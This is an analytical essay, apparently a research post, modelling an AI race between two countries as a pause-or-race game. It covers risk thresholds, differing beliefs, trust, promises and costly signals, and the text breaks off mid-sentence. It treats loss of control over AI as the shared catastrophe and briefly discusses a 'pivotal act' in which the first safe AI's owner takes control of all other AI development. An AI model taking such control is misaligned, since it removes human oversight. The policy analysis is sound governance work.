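Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognize the harm that losing control of AI would do. Much of their evidence is American or British, including a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. A change in American opinion could make a pause possible if the American government were the less worried of the two, but not if the Chinese government were.

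### Three outlooks and their pairings

Governments can differ over the value of the technology as well as its danger. A government might see AI as an ordinary technology that brings useful products and some growth but no decisive power. Or it might see a great prize with a small risk, or a serious danger. The next table gives numbers for each outlook. In all of them, D is −90 and the harm from losing equals the gain from winning.

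| Outlook | W | p | T (races alone) | M (both race) | S (pauses alone) | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 2 | near 0 | about 2 | about 0 | about −2 | 2.2% |
| Prize with a small risk | 10 | 2% | 8 | −1.8 | −11.6 | 10% |
| Serious danger | 10 | 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | 10% |

Three outlooks make six possible pairings:

| Pairing | Who would break a mutual pause | Equilibria |
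|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology and ordinary technology | Both | Both race |
| Ordinary technology and prize | Both | Both race |
| Ordinary technology and serious danger | The country that sees an ordinary technology | Both race |
| Prize and prize | Both | Both race |
| Prize and serious danger | The country that sees a prize | Both race |
| Serious danger and serious danger | Neither | Both pause, or both race |

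A pause can hold only when both countries see a serious danger.

A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology may not think it is racing. In its view, it is supporting a useful industry and has been given no good reason to stop. This makes little difference to a worried rival if the industry's work leads to the same systems. But such a government would give up only about 2 by keeping a pause, compared with 8 for a government that sees a prize, so it might be easier to win over.

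A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology, with W at 2, might still break a pause after being persuaded of the risk. A p of 3 percent would be enough to keep it in the pause if W stayed at 2, but W would probably rise too. Whatever convinced the government that AI could ruin two countries would also suggest that AI was powerful, and so worth more to the winner. With W at 10 and p at 3 percent, racing alone would be worth 7, and the government would still break the pause.

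A pause also has to survive changes of government. If each country's new government had an 80 percent chance of seeing a serious danger, independently of the other country's, both would see it only 64 percent of the time.

### Agreement on p is not enough

Two governments could accept the same scientific report, both put p at 20 percent, and still be unable to keep a pause. Suppose one thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing the race, so its D is −10. A leader might think this way if either outcome would mean losing power and perhaps being killed. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10), or 6, which is more than a mutual pause is worth. This government's threshold is 50 percent, so it races, and a rival with D at −90 races in response.

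The claim that losing is as bad as a catastrophe can therefore mean two things. Katzke and Futerman lower L to the level of D, which doesn't affect the threshold. The leader in this example, who is relatively indifferent to catastrophe, raises D to the level of L, which raises the threshold. Roussel and colleagues avoid building this indifference into their model by letting a catastrophe do more harm than a safe win does good, which an earlier model of the race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow.

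The two countries don't need to agree on p either. A country that puts p at 5 percent would keep a pause if it valued winning at 4 instead of 10, because its threshold would then be about 4.3 percent. In general, a country with a p of 5 percent would reach its threshold if its p rose to 10 percent, its W fell from 10 to about 4.7, or its |D| rose from 90 to 190. Grace's argument that going fast may not be good for the countries that do it is in effect an argument for a lower W. That argument might be easier to win with officials who distrust forecasts of doom.

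Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to later work, but they conjecture that such beliefs will affect whether a moratorium is rational. Their formulas already allow a simple test. In their model, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence, but more slowly and safely. C is the loss from a catastrophe, in multiples of the value of a safe win. Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, with the uncertainty parameter at 0.1, one of the values they use. If its rival pauses, a state can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing, and it prefers to pause only if C is above about 1.6.

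The less worried state again decides the outcome if one state puts C at 3 and the other at 1. The state that puts C at 1 races whatever its rival does. The other state would keep a pause if its rival did, but against a racing rival it expects a payoff of −0.19 from pausing and −0.03 from racing, so it races too.

The idea that the game depends on perceptions predates these models. A Yale student's 2018 essay models two actors deciding whether to abide by a joint regime for safe AI development, which is milder than a pause. Each actor makes its own estimates of how good beneficial AI would be, how bad harmful AI would be, and how likely each is to come from its own programme, its rival's programme and the joint regime. With a perceived benefit of 13, a perceived harm of 7 and a 70 percent chance that a lone programme succeeds, the game is a deadlock. In the essay's example of a prisoner's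 dilemma, each actor trusts its own ability to build beneficial AI more than its rival's.

The student's example of a stag hunt, with a benefit of 7 and a harm of 17, is a game of harmony by the definitions used here. One actor gets −4.9 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting if its rival defects, and the other would also do better to cooperate. This happens because the student adds together the risks from two separate programmes, while in the base model only the first system to arrive matters. In all four of the essay's numerical examples, both actors are in the same game, although its formulas would also allow a mixed pair like A and B.

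### Trusting one's own AI more than the rival's

So far, each country has had a single estimate of the danger, regardless of which country builds the AI. In practice, a government might trust its own engineers, but not its rival's, to control advanced AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* argues that states would prefer coordinated restraint to a risky race, but acknowledges that the argument weakens if states believe they can control the technology.

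Let a be the risk that a country gives its own AI, and b the risk that it gives its rival's. With the usual stakes:

- T = 10 − 100a (the country races alone)
- S = −10 − 80b (the country pauses alone)
- M = −50a − 40b (both race, with an even chance of coming first)

Suppose each country puts *a* at 5 percent and *b* at 30 percent. Each country's AI then has two risk estimates, 5 percent from its builder and 30 percent from the rival, which average 17.5 percent. The table compares what the countries expect with what they would expect if both adopted the average.

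| Payoff | Own AI 5%, rival's AI 30% | Both 17.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R (both pause) | 0 | 0 |
| T (races alone) | 5 | −7.5 |
| M (both race) | −14.5 | −15.75 |
| S (pauses alone) | −34 | −24 |

If both countries used the average estimates, the game would be a stag hunt and they could keep a pause. When they use their own estimates, both race because each thinks it could safely be the only one to build, even though each expects a mutual race to have a very bad payoff of −14.5.

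A country keeps a pause if a is above 10 percent, whatever it thinks of its rival's AI, because only a appears in the formula for T. Distrust of the rival affects how much a country loses by pausing instead of racing when its rival races, which is 19.5 in the left column and 8.25 in the right. If inspectors found that B's laboratories were very careful, A would have less to fear from pausing alone, but it would be just as tempted to cheat. Inspectors would have to find problems in A's own laboratories to reduce that temptation.

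The "saviour premium" comes from this kind of self-trust, which people often express as "better us than them". Tan calls racing for this reason "benevolent preemption" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. According to Tan, all three justify acceleration by claiming to be more competent at safety than their rivals.

Tan reports Altman's argument that AGI led by a democratic United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. This is partly a different claim. A rival's AI might be dangerous because it would escape control, in which case b is high, or because it would stay under the control of a hostile government, in which case L is low. A government could hold the second view even if it thought its rival's engineers were excellent.

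Neither a high b nor a low L gives a country a reason to break a pause that its rival is keeping, because if the country doesn't build the AI, nobody will. It would break the pause if it were confident that its own AI would be safe, and that confidence often accompanies the argument.

### Why the more optimistic country may be wrong

Tan links benevolent preemption to the "unilateralist's curse", a term that Bostrom and colleagues introduced in 2016. The curse applies when any one member of a group can take an action that affects them all. The member most optimistic about the action is the most likely to take it, and that optimism may be mistaken.

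The curse can affect two honest, unbiased countries. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 12 percent, so that a pause could hold if both countries knew it. Each country makes its own estimate, which is equally likely to be 6 percent or 18 percent and so is correct on average. Both estimates are above the threshold only if both are 18 percent, which happens one time in four if the errors are independent. In the other three cases, at least one country underestimates the danger and both race.

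If the two countries relied on the same scientific panel, they would make the same error. Both would get an estimate of 18 percent half the time, so a pause would be possible twice as often as when each relied on its own experts, even though the panel was no more accurate. But when the panel underestimated the danger, nobody would be left to argue for a higher estimate.

### Where the disagreement comes from

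Whether two reasonable governments could still disagree after learning each other's estimates depends on why the estimates differ. Abraham and colleagues list two possible reasons as separate extensions of their model. Countries might have private information, such as the results of secret tests, or they might perceive the risks differently despite having the same information.

The distinction matters because of a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann about priors, the probabilities that people start with before they see any particular evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann considered two people who have the same prior but then receive different evidence. He proved that if their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and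 so on without end. The two people don't have to show each other their evidence, because each can infer something about the other's evidence from the other's probability.

For example, suppose A and B both start with a p of 10 percent, and each runs secret tests. A's tests raise its estimate to 20 percent, and B's lower its estimate to 5 percent. A's odds have gone from 1:9 to 1:4, a multiplier of 2.25. B's have gone from 1:9 to 1:19, a multiplier of about 0.47. If the two sets of tests are independent evidence, each country can use the other's estimate to work out the other's multiplier, then apply both multipliers to the starting odds. The combined odds are about 0.118:1, a probability of 10.6 percent. Both countries are now just above the threshold, and a pause can hold.

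The result of sharing information depends on the countries' prior. If both had started at 5 percent, B's tests would have provided no new information, and B should adopt A's 20 percent. If both had started at 20 percent, A should come down to 5 percent, and the two would agree and race. Sharing information can therefore make a pause more or less likely, depending on what the information is.

Aumann's theorem implies that countries with a common prior could not remain at 20 and 5 percent once both figures were common knowledge. If the disagreement lasts, they started from different priors, at least one of them is not reasoning as the theorem requires, or they don't fully believe each other's figures.

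The economist Stephen Morris argued in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that rationality alone does not require people to have the same prior. Long experience of the same events tends to bring people's estimates together, as it does for insurers who all have the same accident records. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence, so two governments with different priors have much less evidence to bring their estimates together.

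AI researchers disagree widely about the risk despite having access to much of the same published evidence. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey didn't ask specifically about a race between two countries. Still, 10 percent is the threshold in the base model, so the researchers divide roughly in half around it. If each government held the view of a researcher picked at random, both would be at or above the threshold only about 14 to 26 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless use the survey to help justify giving both countries the same estimate of 15 percent.

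### Whether the disagreement can last

A pause requires only that each country's estimate of the risk be above its own threshold, not that the two estimates match. New evidence can raise both estimates enough while leaving them far apart. Suppose there is a public accident of a kind that is three times as likely if racing leads to catastrophe as if racing is safe. A's estimate would rise from 20 to 43 percent and B's from 5 to 14 percent. The gap between them would grow from 15 to 29 percentage points, but a pause could now hold. A government that saw a prize with a 2 percent risk would raise its estimate to only about 6 percent and would still race. A government that was certain racing was safe would not change its estimate at all.

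This assumes that both countries interpret the accident in the same way. If engineers contained it quickly, A might see a narrow escape while B might see proof that the safeguards worked. The accident would then move their estimates of the risk further apart, and B's could even fall.

Tan observes that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025, as researchers were warning of existential risk, and considers this consistent with the suicide region. Disagreement about the risk could also explain it, since the researchers may have become more worried while the people who set the pace did not.

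A government has particular reason to doubt a warning that comes from its rival. In the first example, each country benefits if the other pauses. If B pauses, A can pause safely and get 0 instead of −18, and if A pauses, B can race alone and get 5 instead of −4.5. Each would therefore like the other to believe that AI is very dangerous, whatever it believes itself. If A announced that secret tests had revealed a serious danger, B would have to consider whether A was sharing evidence or trying to slow it down. Aumann's theorem assumes that the two probabilities are common knowledge, but the probability a government announces to its rival may not be the one it acts on.

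## What if neither country knows what the other believes?

So far, we have assumed that each country knows the other's estimate of the risk. Real governments have to guess it from speeches, budgets and intelligence reports. A pause can then fail even when both countries are worried enough to keep it.

Suppose both countries put p at 12 percent, above the 10 percent threshold, but neither knows this about the other. Each thinks there is a 75 percent chance that its rival shares its estimate and a 25 percent chance that the rival puts p at 5 percent and will race regardless. Either country would keep a pause if it were certain that the other would, but a 75 percent chance is too low. Both therefore race, each with an expected payoff of −10.8 instead of the 0 it could have had.

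### How sure a country must be

Let q be the probability, in a country's own judgement, that its rival will pause. The country can then expect:

- By pausing: qR + (1 − q)S
- By racing: qT + (1 − q)M

Pausing is better when q(R − T) is greater than (1 − q)(M − S). R − T is what the country gains by pausing instead of racing if the rival pauses, and M − S is what it loses by pausing if the rival races. Solving for q gives the required confidence, the lowest q at which pausing is the country's best choice:

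q* = (M − S) / ((M − S) + (R − T))

When p is 20 percent, M − S is 8 and R − T is 10, so q* is 8/18, or 44 percent. When p is 12 percent, M − S is 8.8 but R − T is only 2, so q* is 8.8/10.8, or 81 percent.

| p | R − T | M − S | Required confidence, q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 11% | 1 | 8.9 | 90% |
| 12% | 2 | 8.8 | 81% |
| 15% | 5 | 8.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 26% |

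A more worried country needs less trust in its rival to pause, mainly because racing against a rival that has paused looks worse to it. Evidence of danger therefore remains useful after both countries have crossed the threshold. If new evidence raises their risk estimates from 11 to 15 percent, the game is still a stag hunt, but each country can keep to a pause with a rival it trusts much less.

In the RAND game, the required confidence that the rival will hold back is the expected gain from accelerating divided by the added danger, c. With a gain of 16 and a c of 20, it is 80 percent. Abraham and colleagues describe mutual restraint in such a case as just as stable as mutual acceleration, but a country that saw more than a 20 percent chance of its rival accelerating would accelerate too.

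### When the rival's choice is a coin toss

A country with no idea what its rival will do might treat the rival's choice as a coin toss. In a symmetric game like this one, the equilibrium that is the better bet on that assumption is risk-dominant. Mutual pause is risk-dominant when q* is below 50 percent, which means that R − T is greater than M − S. If losing is as bad as winning is good, this happens when p is above

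2W / (2W + |D|)

With W at 10 and |D| at 90, the result is 20/110, or about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, a pause is possible but fragile, because both countries prefer it, yet each would race if it thought the other was equally likely to pause or race.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people often fail to cooperate in games like this. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play three versions of a stag hunt for small sums. Players got 90 each if both cooperated and 70 each if both played safe. If only one cooperated, the one who played safe got 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. These payoffs imply a required confidence (q*) of 67, 86 and 88 percent. When the students could not communicate, they cooperated 40, 35 and 29 percent of the time, and both players cooperated in only 16 percent of games. Cooperation also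 declined over the ten rounds. The differences in cooperation between the versions could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that cooperation is difficult when q* is high than that it falls steadily as q* rises.

### What fear of losing does to trust

L affects the required confidence, because a country that pauses while its rival races is more likely to lose. L does not affect the pause threshold. The next table keeps p at 20 percent, so R − T is 10 in every row.

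| Payoff from losing safely, L | M − S | Required confidence, q* | p above which mutual pause is risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 29% | 14% |
| −10 | 8 | 44% | 18% |
| −50 | 24 | 71% | 31% |
| −90 | 40 | 80% | 40% |

If L falls from −10 to −50, the required confidence rises from 44 to 71 percent, although the threshold stays at 10 percent. Two countries that greatly fear losing may therefore race even though the game is still a stag hunt. A believable promise that the winner would share the benefits and leave the loser alone could make a pause easier to reach, even if neither country changed its mind about the danger.

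Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about trust. They argue that the critical level of confidence, q*, falls as the difference in value between mutual pause and mutual race widens. Since they think this difference is enormous, they expect that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work. Their illustrative matrix implies a q* of only 11 percent.

However, the formula for q* does not contain the difference between R and M. When L falls from −10 to −50, that difference widens from 18 to 34, yet the country needs more confidence in its rival. Katzke and Futerman also treat losing as no better than a catastrophe, which means an L of −90. At that value, q* is 68 percent when p is 20 percent, even if W is only 1. Their assumptions make a pause more desirable but also make it harder for a state to risk trusting its rival.

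### How suspicion spreads

A country also has to consider its rival's doubts about it. The economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) turn this story into a model in which two countries decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that refrains while its rival builds loses d. Building costs a country c, but it also gains μ if its rival refrains. Each country knows its own cost but not its rival's, although both know how likely each possible cost is.

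A country whose cost is below μ is a committed racer, meaning that it builds whatever it expects its rival to do. For every other country, the game is a stag hunt. A country whose cost is only slightly above μ has little reason to refrain, so it builds if there is even a small chance that its rival is a committed racer. This makes any given rival more likely to build, so countries with slightly higher costs build too, and so on.

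The same thing can happen in the base model if each country's p is private. A country that thinks its rival will race with probability r will race if its own p is below 1/(10 − 9r). Suppose each country knows only that its rival's p is between 9 and 19 percent, with every value equally likely. There is then a one in ten chance that the rival's p is below 10 percent, the threshold when r is zero, in which case the rival will race whatever it expects the other country to do.

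| Step of reasoning | Chance that the rival races | A government races if its p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 32% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 18% |
| 5 | 92% | 58% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

By the fifth step, every possible government races. Two governments that both put p at 19 percent would race against each other without either making a mistake in its reasoning, although each would keep a pause with a partner it trusted.

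Suspicion does not always spread this far. If the possible estimates range from 8 to 28 percent, one government in ten is again certain to race, but suspicion can stop spreading when the chance of the rival racing reaches 23 percent. Governments that put p above about 12.6 percent can then pause, because that chance is too low to make them race too. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

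In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the spiral is complete if, for every possible cost c, the share of countries with costs below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. Everyone then builds in the only equilibrium, however rare committed racers are, as long as there are some. This condition holds, for example, when all costs are equally likely. It fails when low-cost countries are rare enough, and some countries can then refrain if μ is small.

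The spiral requires doubt on both sides. In the example with estimates from 9 to 19 percent, suppose everyone knew that country A's p was 15 percent. B could then expect A to pause, so B would race only if its own p was below 10 percent. The chance that B would pause would be 90 percent, well above the 63 percent A needs to justify pausing. So one country could stop the spiral by making its own belief known, even if it learned nothing about its rival's, though it would still run a 10 percent risk of pausing alone.

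The spiral also requires a range of possible rivals with estimates just above the threshold, who would like to pause but are easily frightened out of it. Suppose instead that one possible rival in ten was a committed racer and the other nine all put p at 20 percent. A worried government could then be 90 percent sure that its rival would pause, and it would need to be only 44 percent sure to pause itself.

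Baliga and Sjöström assume that one country's type reveals nothing about the other's. This assumption suits weapons costs better than beliefs about AI, since governments can read much of the same research. But a fragile pause may fail even if both governments see similar evidence. Baliga and Sjöström cite a 1993 model by Carlsson and van Damme in which both players observe the payoffs with small errors and, under certain conditions, each makes the risk-dominant choice. With the usual stakes, two governments that observed the danger with small errors would race if their estimates were between 10 and 18 percent, although both preferred to pause.

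### Does a promise prove anything?

If two worried countries promise each other that they will pause, the promises are little evidence that either will do so. Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990, reasoning that a country benefits from its rival's pause whatever it plans to do itself. When p is 20 percent, the rival's pause raises a country's payoff from −26 to 0 if the country also pauses and from −18 to −10 if it races, so it would promise to pause in either case. Aumann concluded, in a passage that Charness quotes, that an agreement on the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

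In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) distinguish two reasons to believe a promise. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would have a reason to keep it when expecting to be believed. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true. In a stag hunt, a promise to pause is self-committing but not self-signaling. In a prisoner's dilemma it is neither, since the speaker would race even if the rival believed it. Farrell and Rabin grant that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talking would still do much to help two stag hunters cooperate.

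Their suspicion is reasonable because a country in a stag hunt does better to keep its promise to pause if it expects its rival to believe the promise and pause too. It would break its word only if it doubted that the rival would believe it. Aumann's own example also requires a lot of confidence. Two cooperators get 9 each and two players who play safe get 7 each, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and a player who exploits one gets 8. A player must therefore be 88 percent confident that the other will cooperate, so even slight doubts about a promise would be enough to prevent cooperation. A country that needs only 44 percent confidence can act on a much less reliable promise.

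The economist Joseph Farrell had earlier found Aumann's criticism compelling if the speaker has already chosen what to do, but less clearly so if the speaker chooses after making the promise. Charness tested both orders by having one player in each pair send a written message.

| Charness's experiment | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before the sender's choice | 86% |
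| Stag hunt, message after the sender's choice | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before the sender's choice | 2% |

When players sent a message before choosing, they nearly always promised to cooperate, and they kept their promise 94 percent of the time. When they chose first, the results varied widely between groups and, by the strictest test, did not clearly differ from the results without messages. A government that approves a secret crash programme before signing a treaty is in a similar position to the players who chose first. A treaty may be worth more if countries sign it before they settle their plans.

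Other experiments have found weaker effects. In one by Clark, Kay and Sefton, both players sent messages, and cooperation rose only from 19 to 42 percent. Charness used their payoffs with messages from one player, and both players cooperated in 84 percent of games. He was not certain why the results differed. Diplomacy normally involves messages from both sides, so his figures may overstate how much cooperation it would produce.

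A more serious difficulty is that the students knew which game they were playing, whereas a government doesn't know whether its rival sees a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Players in both games promise to cooperate. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of senders made that promise, but only about a tenth of those kept their word. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is worried enough to keep a pause, and that governments make promises as often as these students did. After B promises to pause, A should raise its estimate only to about 64 percent. A promise can help two countries coordinate if they already know they are both worried, but it is weak evidence that the rival is worried.

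### What countries can learn from talk

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can sometimes reveal private information. Complete honesty would not last, because if only peaceful countries called themselves doves, a self-declared hawk would alarm its rival, and aggressive countries would claim to be doves too. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the most aggressive countries pretend to be doves, while countries moderately inclined to build weapons admit to being hawks.

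| Country | Message | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Refrains if the rival also says "hawk", otherwise builds |
| Normal | Dove | Refrains if the rival also says "dove", otherwise builds |

A fairly tough country admits to being a hawk because it cares most about matching its rival's choice, and after that message it knows what the rival will do. Its honesty also helps normal countries, because two countries that have both said "dove" know that neither is fairly tough. That leaves fewer types through which suspicion could spread.

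This kind of talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero if committed racers are rare enough, though they may have to be very rare. Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, d is 120 and μ is 1, so that 1 percent of countries are committed racers. Without talk, every country builds. With talk, both countries refrain about 63 percent of the time, and about 15 percent of countries say "dove" and then build. Most of these aren't committed racers. They build because they can't be sure that a rival that says "dove" is sincere.

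For talk to work at all, peaceful countries have to accept some risk that a committed racer will build while they refrain, because committed racers would never willingly identify themselves. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement, in which Germany accepted a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's. The British could not easily judge Hitler's military strength but thought that trusting him was a chance worth taking. Both sides may have been sincere in the American and Soviet test ban treaty of 1963. The equilibrium also depends on each side interpreting the other's messages correctly. In other equilibria, countries ignore what they hear, or talk prevents an arms race only about half the time.

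### Signals that cost something

A country can give better evidence of its beliefs by doing something a less worried country would not do. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of such costly signals and applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. He argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

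The base model meets this condition. A government with a p of 20 percent gains 18 from persuading its rival to pause instead of race, while a government with a p of 5 percent, which would then race alone, gains only 9.5. The more worried government should therefore be willing to give up more to be believed.

Suppose each country sees a 40 percent chance that its rival puts p at 20 percent and a 60 percent chance that it puts p at 5 percent. A worried country needs to be 44 percent confident that its rival is also worried, so both race. Now suppose each country can first take a step that lowers its own payoff, such as cancelling a large training run, and that they pause only if both take it. A worried country that takes the step has a 40 percent chance of gaining 18, for an expected gain of 7.2. An unworried country has a 40 percent chance of gaining 9.5, for an expected gain of 3.8. If the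 step itself lowers a country's payoff by 5, only worried countries take it, so two worried countries can identify each other and pause.

A step that lowers a country's payoff by less than 3.8 does not show that the country is worried, since an unworried country would also take it, and a step that lowers it by more than 7.2 is not worth taking. For the two governments in the opening example, which both put p at 12 percent, the loss would have to be between about 7.1 and 8.1. Countries just above the threshold need the most reassurance but have the least room for error in choosing a signal. They also have to agree on how large the loss is, which is difficult if one side suspects that the cancelled training run was going to fail anyway.

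Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change states' payoffs when their survival is at stake. A costly signal can work without changing the payoffs of the later choice between pausing and racing, as long as an unworried government would be unwilling to send it.

Scholars of international relations disagree about how often signals of this kind work. Some think states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states will compete. Others think peaceful states can usually find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be believed but is not too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. The experiments can't show whether a government would interpret a cancelled training run the way the model requires.

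An announcement can become costly if other people act on it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, argues that leaders can reveal their intentions just by saying they will cooperate, if competitive markets make expensive adjustments in response. If a president announced an AI pause and investors believed it, they might sell shares in AI companies and stop financing new data centres. A president who secretly intended to race would have good reason to avoid that. But if investors did not believe the announcement, they would do nothing, and the rival government would learn little from it.

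## When would a country pause even if its rival raced?

In the base model, a country whose rival is racing always does best to race too, because two racers are assumed to be no more dangerous than one, so its choice affects only who wins. The model's assumptions may be wrong. For example, a second racer might make a catastrophe more likely, or a country with a long lead might be able to slow down and still win.

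### When a second racer adds danger

Let p1 be the chance of catastrophe if one country races, and p2 the chance if both do. The payoffs against a racing rival become:

- S = (1 − p1)L + p1D (the country pauses alone)
- M = ½(1 − p2)(W + L) + p2D (both race)

If losing is as bad as winning is good, so that L = −W, pausing alone is better than joining the race when

(p2 − p1)|D| > (1 − p1)W

The left side is the expected loss the country avoids by staying out, and the right side is what it gives up by letting its rival win. With W at 10, |D| at 90 and p1 at 10 percent, the right side is 9, so the country would pause only if p2 were above 20 percent.

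| Risk with one racer, p1 | Pausing alone is best if p2 is above | Points the second racer must add |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.6% | 10.6 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 20% | 28.9% | 8.9 |
| 30% | 37.8% | 7.8 |

Suppose p1 is 20 percent and p2 is 40 percent. If its rival races, a country gets −26 by pausing and −36 by racing. If its rival pauses, it gets 0 by pausing and −10 by racing. It therefore pauses whatever its rival does, and the game is a harmony game.

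When p1 is below the 10 percent threshold, the danger added by a second racer can change the game. Suppose p1 is 5 percent and p2 is 20 percent. Against a rival that pauses, a country gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. Against a rival that races, it gets −18 by racing and −14 by pausing. Each country therefore wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The game has two equilibria in which one country races and the other pauses, so each country has a reason to convince the other that it won't pause.

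The danger a second racer adds depends on what happens after the first AI arrives. In the base model, the first AI settles the outcome, so a second racer adds no danger and p2 equals p1. A comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that if the loser's uncontrolled AI could still cause a catastrophe, the game could be harmony, where each country prefers to pause whatever its rival does, across the whole upper range of risk.

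To see where that range begins, suppose each country's AI has the same independent chance p of being uncontrollable. Let h be the chance that a safe first AI fails to stop an uncontrolled second one. A country then does best to pause alone if p > W/(h|D|). If a safe AI offers no protection (h = 1), p has to be above 11.1 percent, barely higher than the pause threshold. If h is one half, p has to be above 22 percent. If h is below one in nine, pausing alone is never best.

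With these stakes, the forum comment *Claim* gets the same 11.1 percent by assuming that safety depends on two "coin flips" instead of one when both sides race. According to its title, credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive the race. In a pivotal act, the owner of the first safe AI takes control of all other AI development. Governments that believe in such a plan believe that h is close to zero and that a second racer adds little danger, so they have one less reason to stay out of the race.

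The assumption that the two AIs fail independently may be too strong. American and Chinese developers use similar methods, and if those methods have a common flaw, the AIs are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe. A second racer would then add little risk, even if a safe AI offered no protection against an unsafe one.

A second racer might also make the first one hurry. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter the race. An article in TIME lists the extra danger from additional parties speeding up as one way AI differs from an ordinary arms race. Neither source estimates the effect for two countries, and the required increase of ten or so percentage points is large if p1 is only 5 percent.

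An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the suicide region argument and calls the shared risk "a fixed condition of the game". But a shared risk can still depend on what each country does. If a country could lower everyone's risk from 40 to 20 percent by staying out of the race, it would have a selfish reason to do so, because its own risk would fall too.

Pausing alone can also be rational if a catastrophe would mainly hurt the country that causes it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which only developers who have ignored safety lose their gains in a disaster. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, safe behaviour tends to spread without regulation if the chance of disaster is above about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be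 better off if developers behaved safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads. The model fits a product failure that ruins one company better than it fits a loss of control over superintelligence.

### When a country trusts its rival's AI more than its own

Now suppose again that a second racer adds no danger, but that a country puts the risk from its own AI at *a* and the risk from its rival's at *b*. With the usual stakes, it gets −10 − 80b by pausing alone and −50a − 40b if both race. Pausing alone is better when

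a > 0.2 + 0.8b

| Risk from the rival's AI, b | A country pauses alone if its own risk, a, is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |

If both countries race, either could win, but if only one races, it wins. A country would therefore pause while its rival raced only if it would rather have its rival build the technology than build it itself. This is a demanding condition, and a lead doesn't change it, because a lead affects only each country's chance of winning.

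Few governments would say they would pause while a rival raced. The most likely exception is a country that is behind and could catch up only by neglecting safety. If it put the risk from its own AI at 40 percent and the risk from the leader's at 10 percent, its expected payoff would be −18 from pausing and −24 from racing. If the leader were friendly, so that losing was worth 0 instead of −10, the lagging country in this example would pause once its own risk was above 19 percent instead of 28.

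### A lead for one side

A country with a long lead might be able to slow down and still finish first. The base model excludes this because a country that pauses cannot win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses keeps developing AI slowly and safely, so it could still win. Even if both countries pause, one of them wins. Their results are therefore about slower, safer development, although they call it a moratorium.

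The model has five quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- k is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The paper calls it W. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − k, so when k is 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is again the harm from a catastrophe, in multiples of the value of a safe win.
- s is the chance that a racing state's AI is safe. The paper sets it at 0.85. A state that pauses is certain to be safe.
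- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead matters.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With σ at 0.1, this is 50 percent at parity and 88 percent with a lead Δ of 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses gains a further 1 − s, or 0.15, on its rival, which multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

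Write Q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ. A state whose rival pauses prefers to pause if

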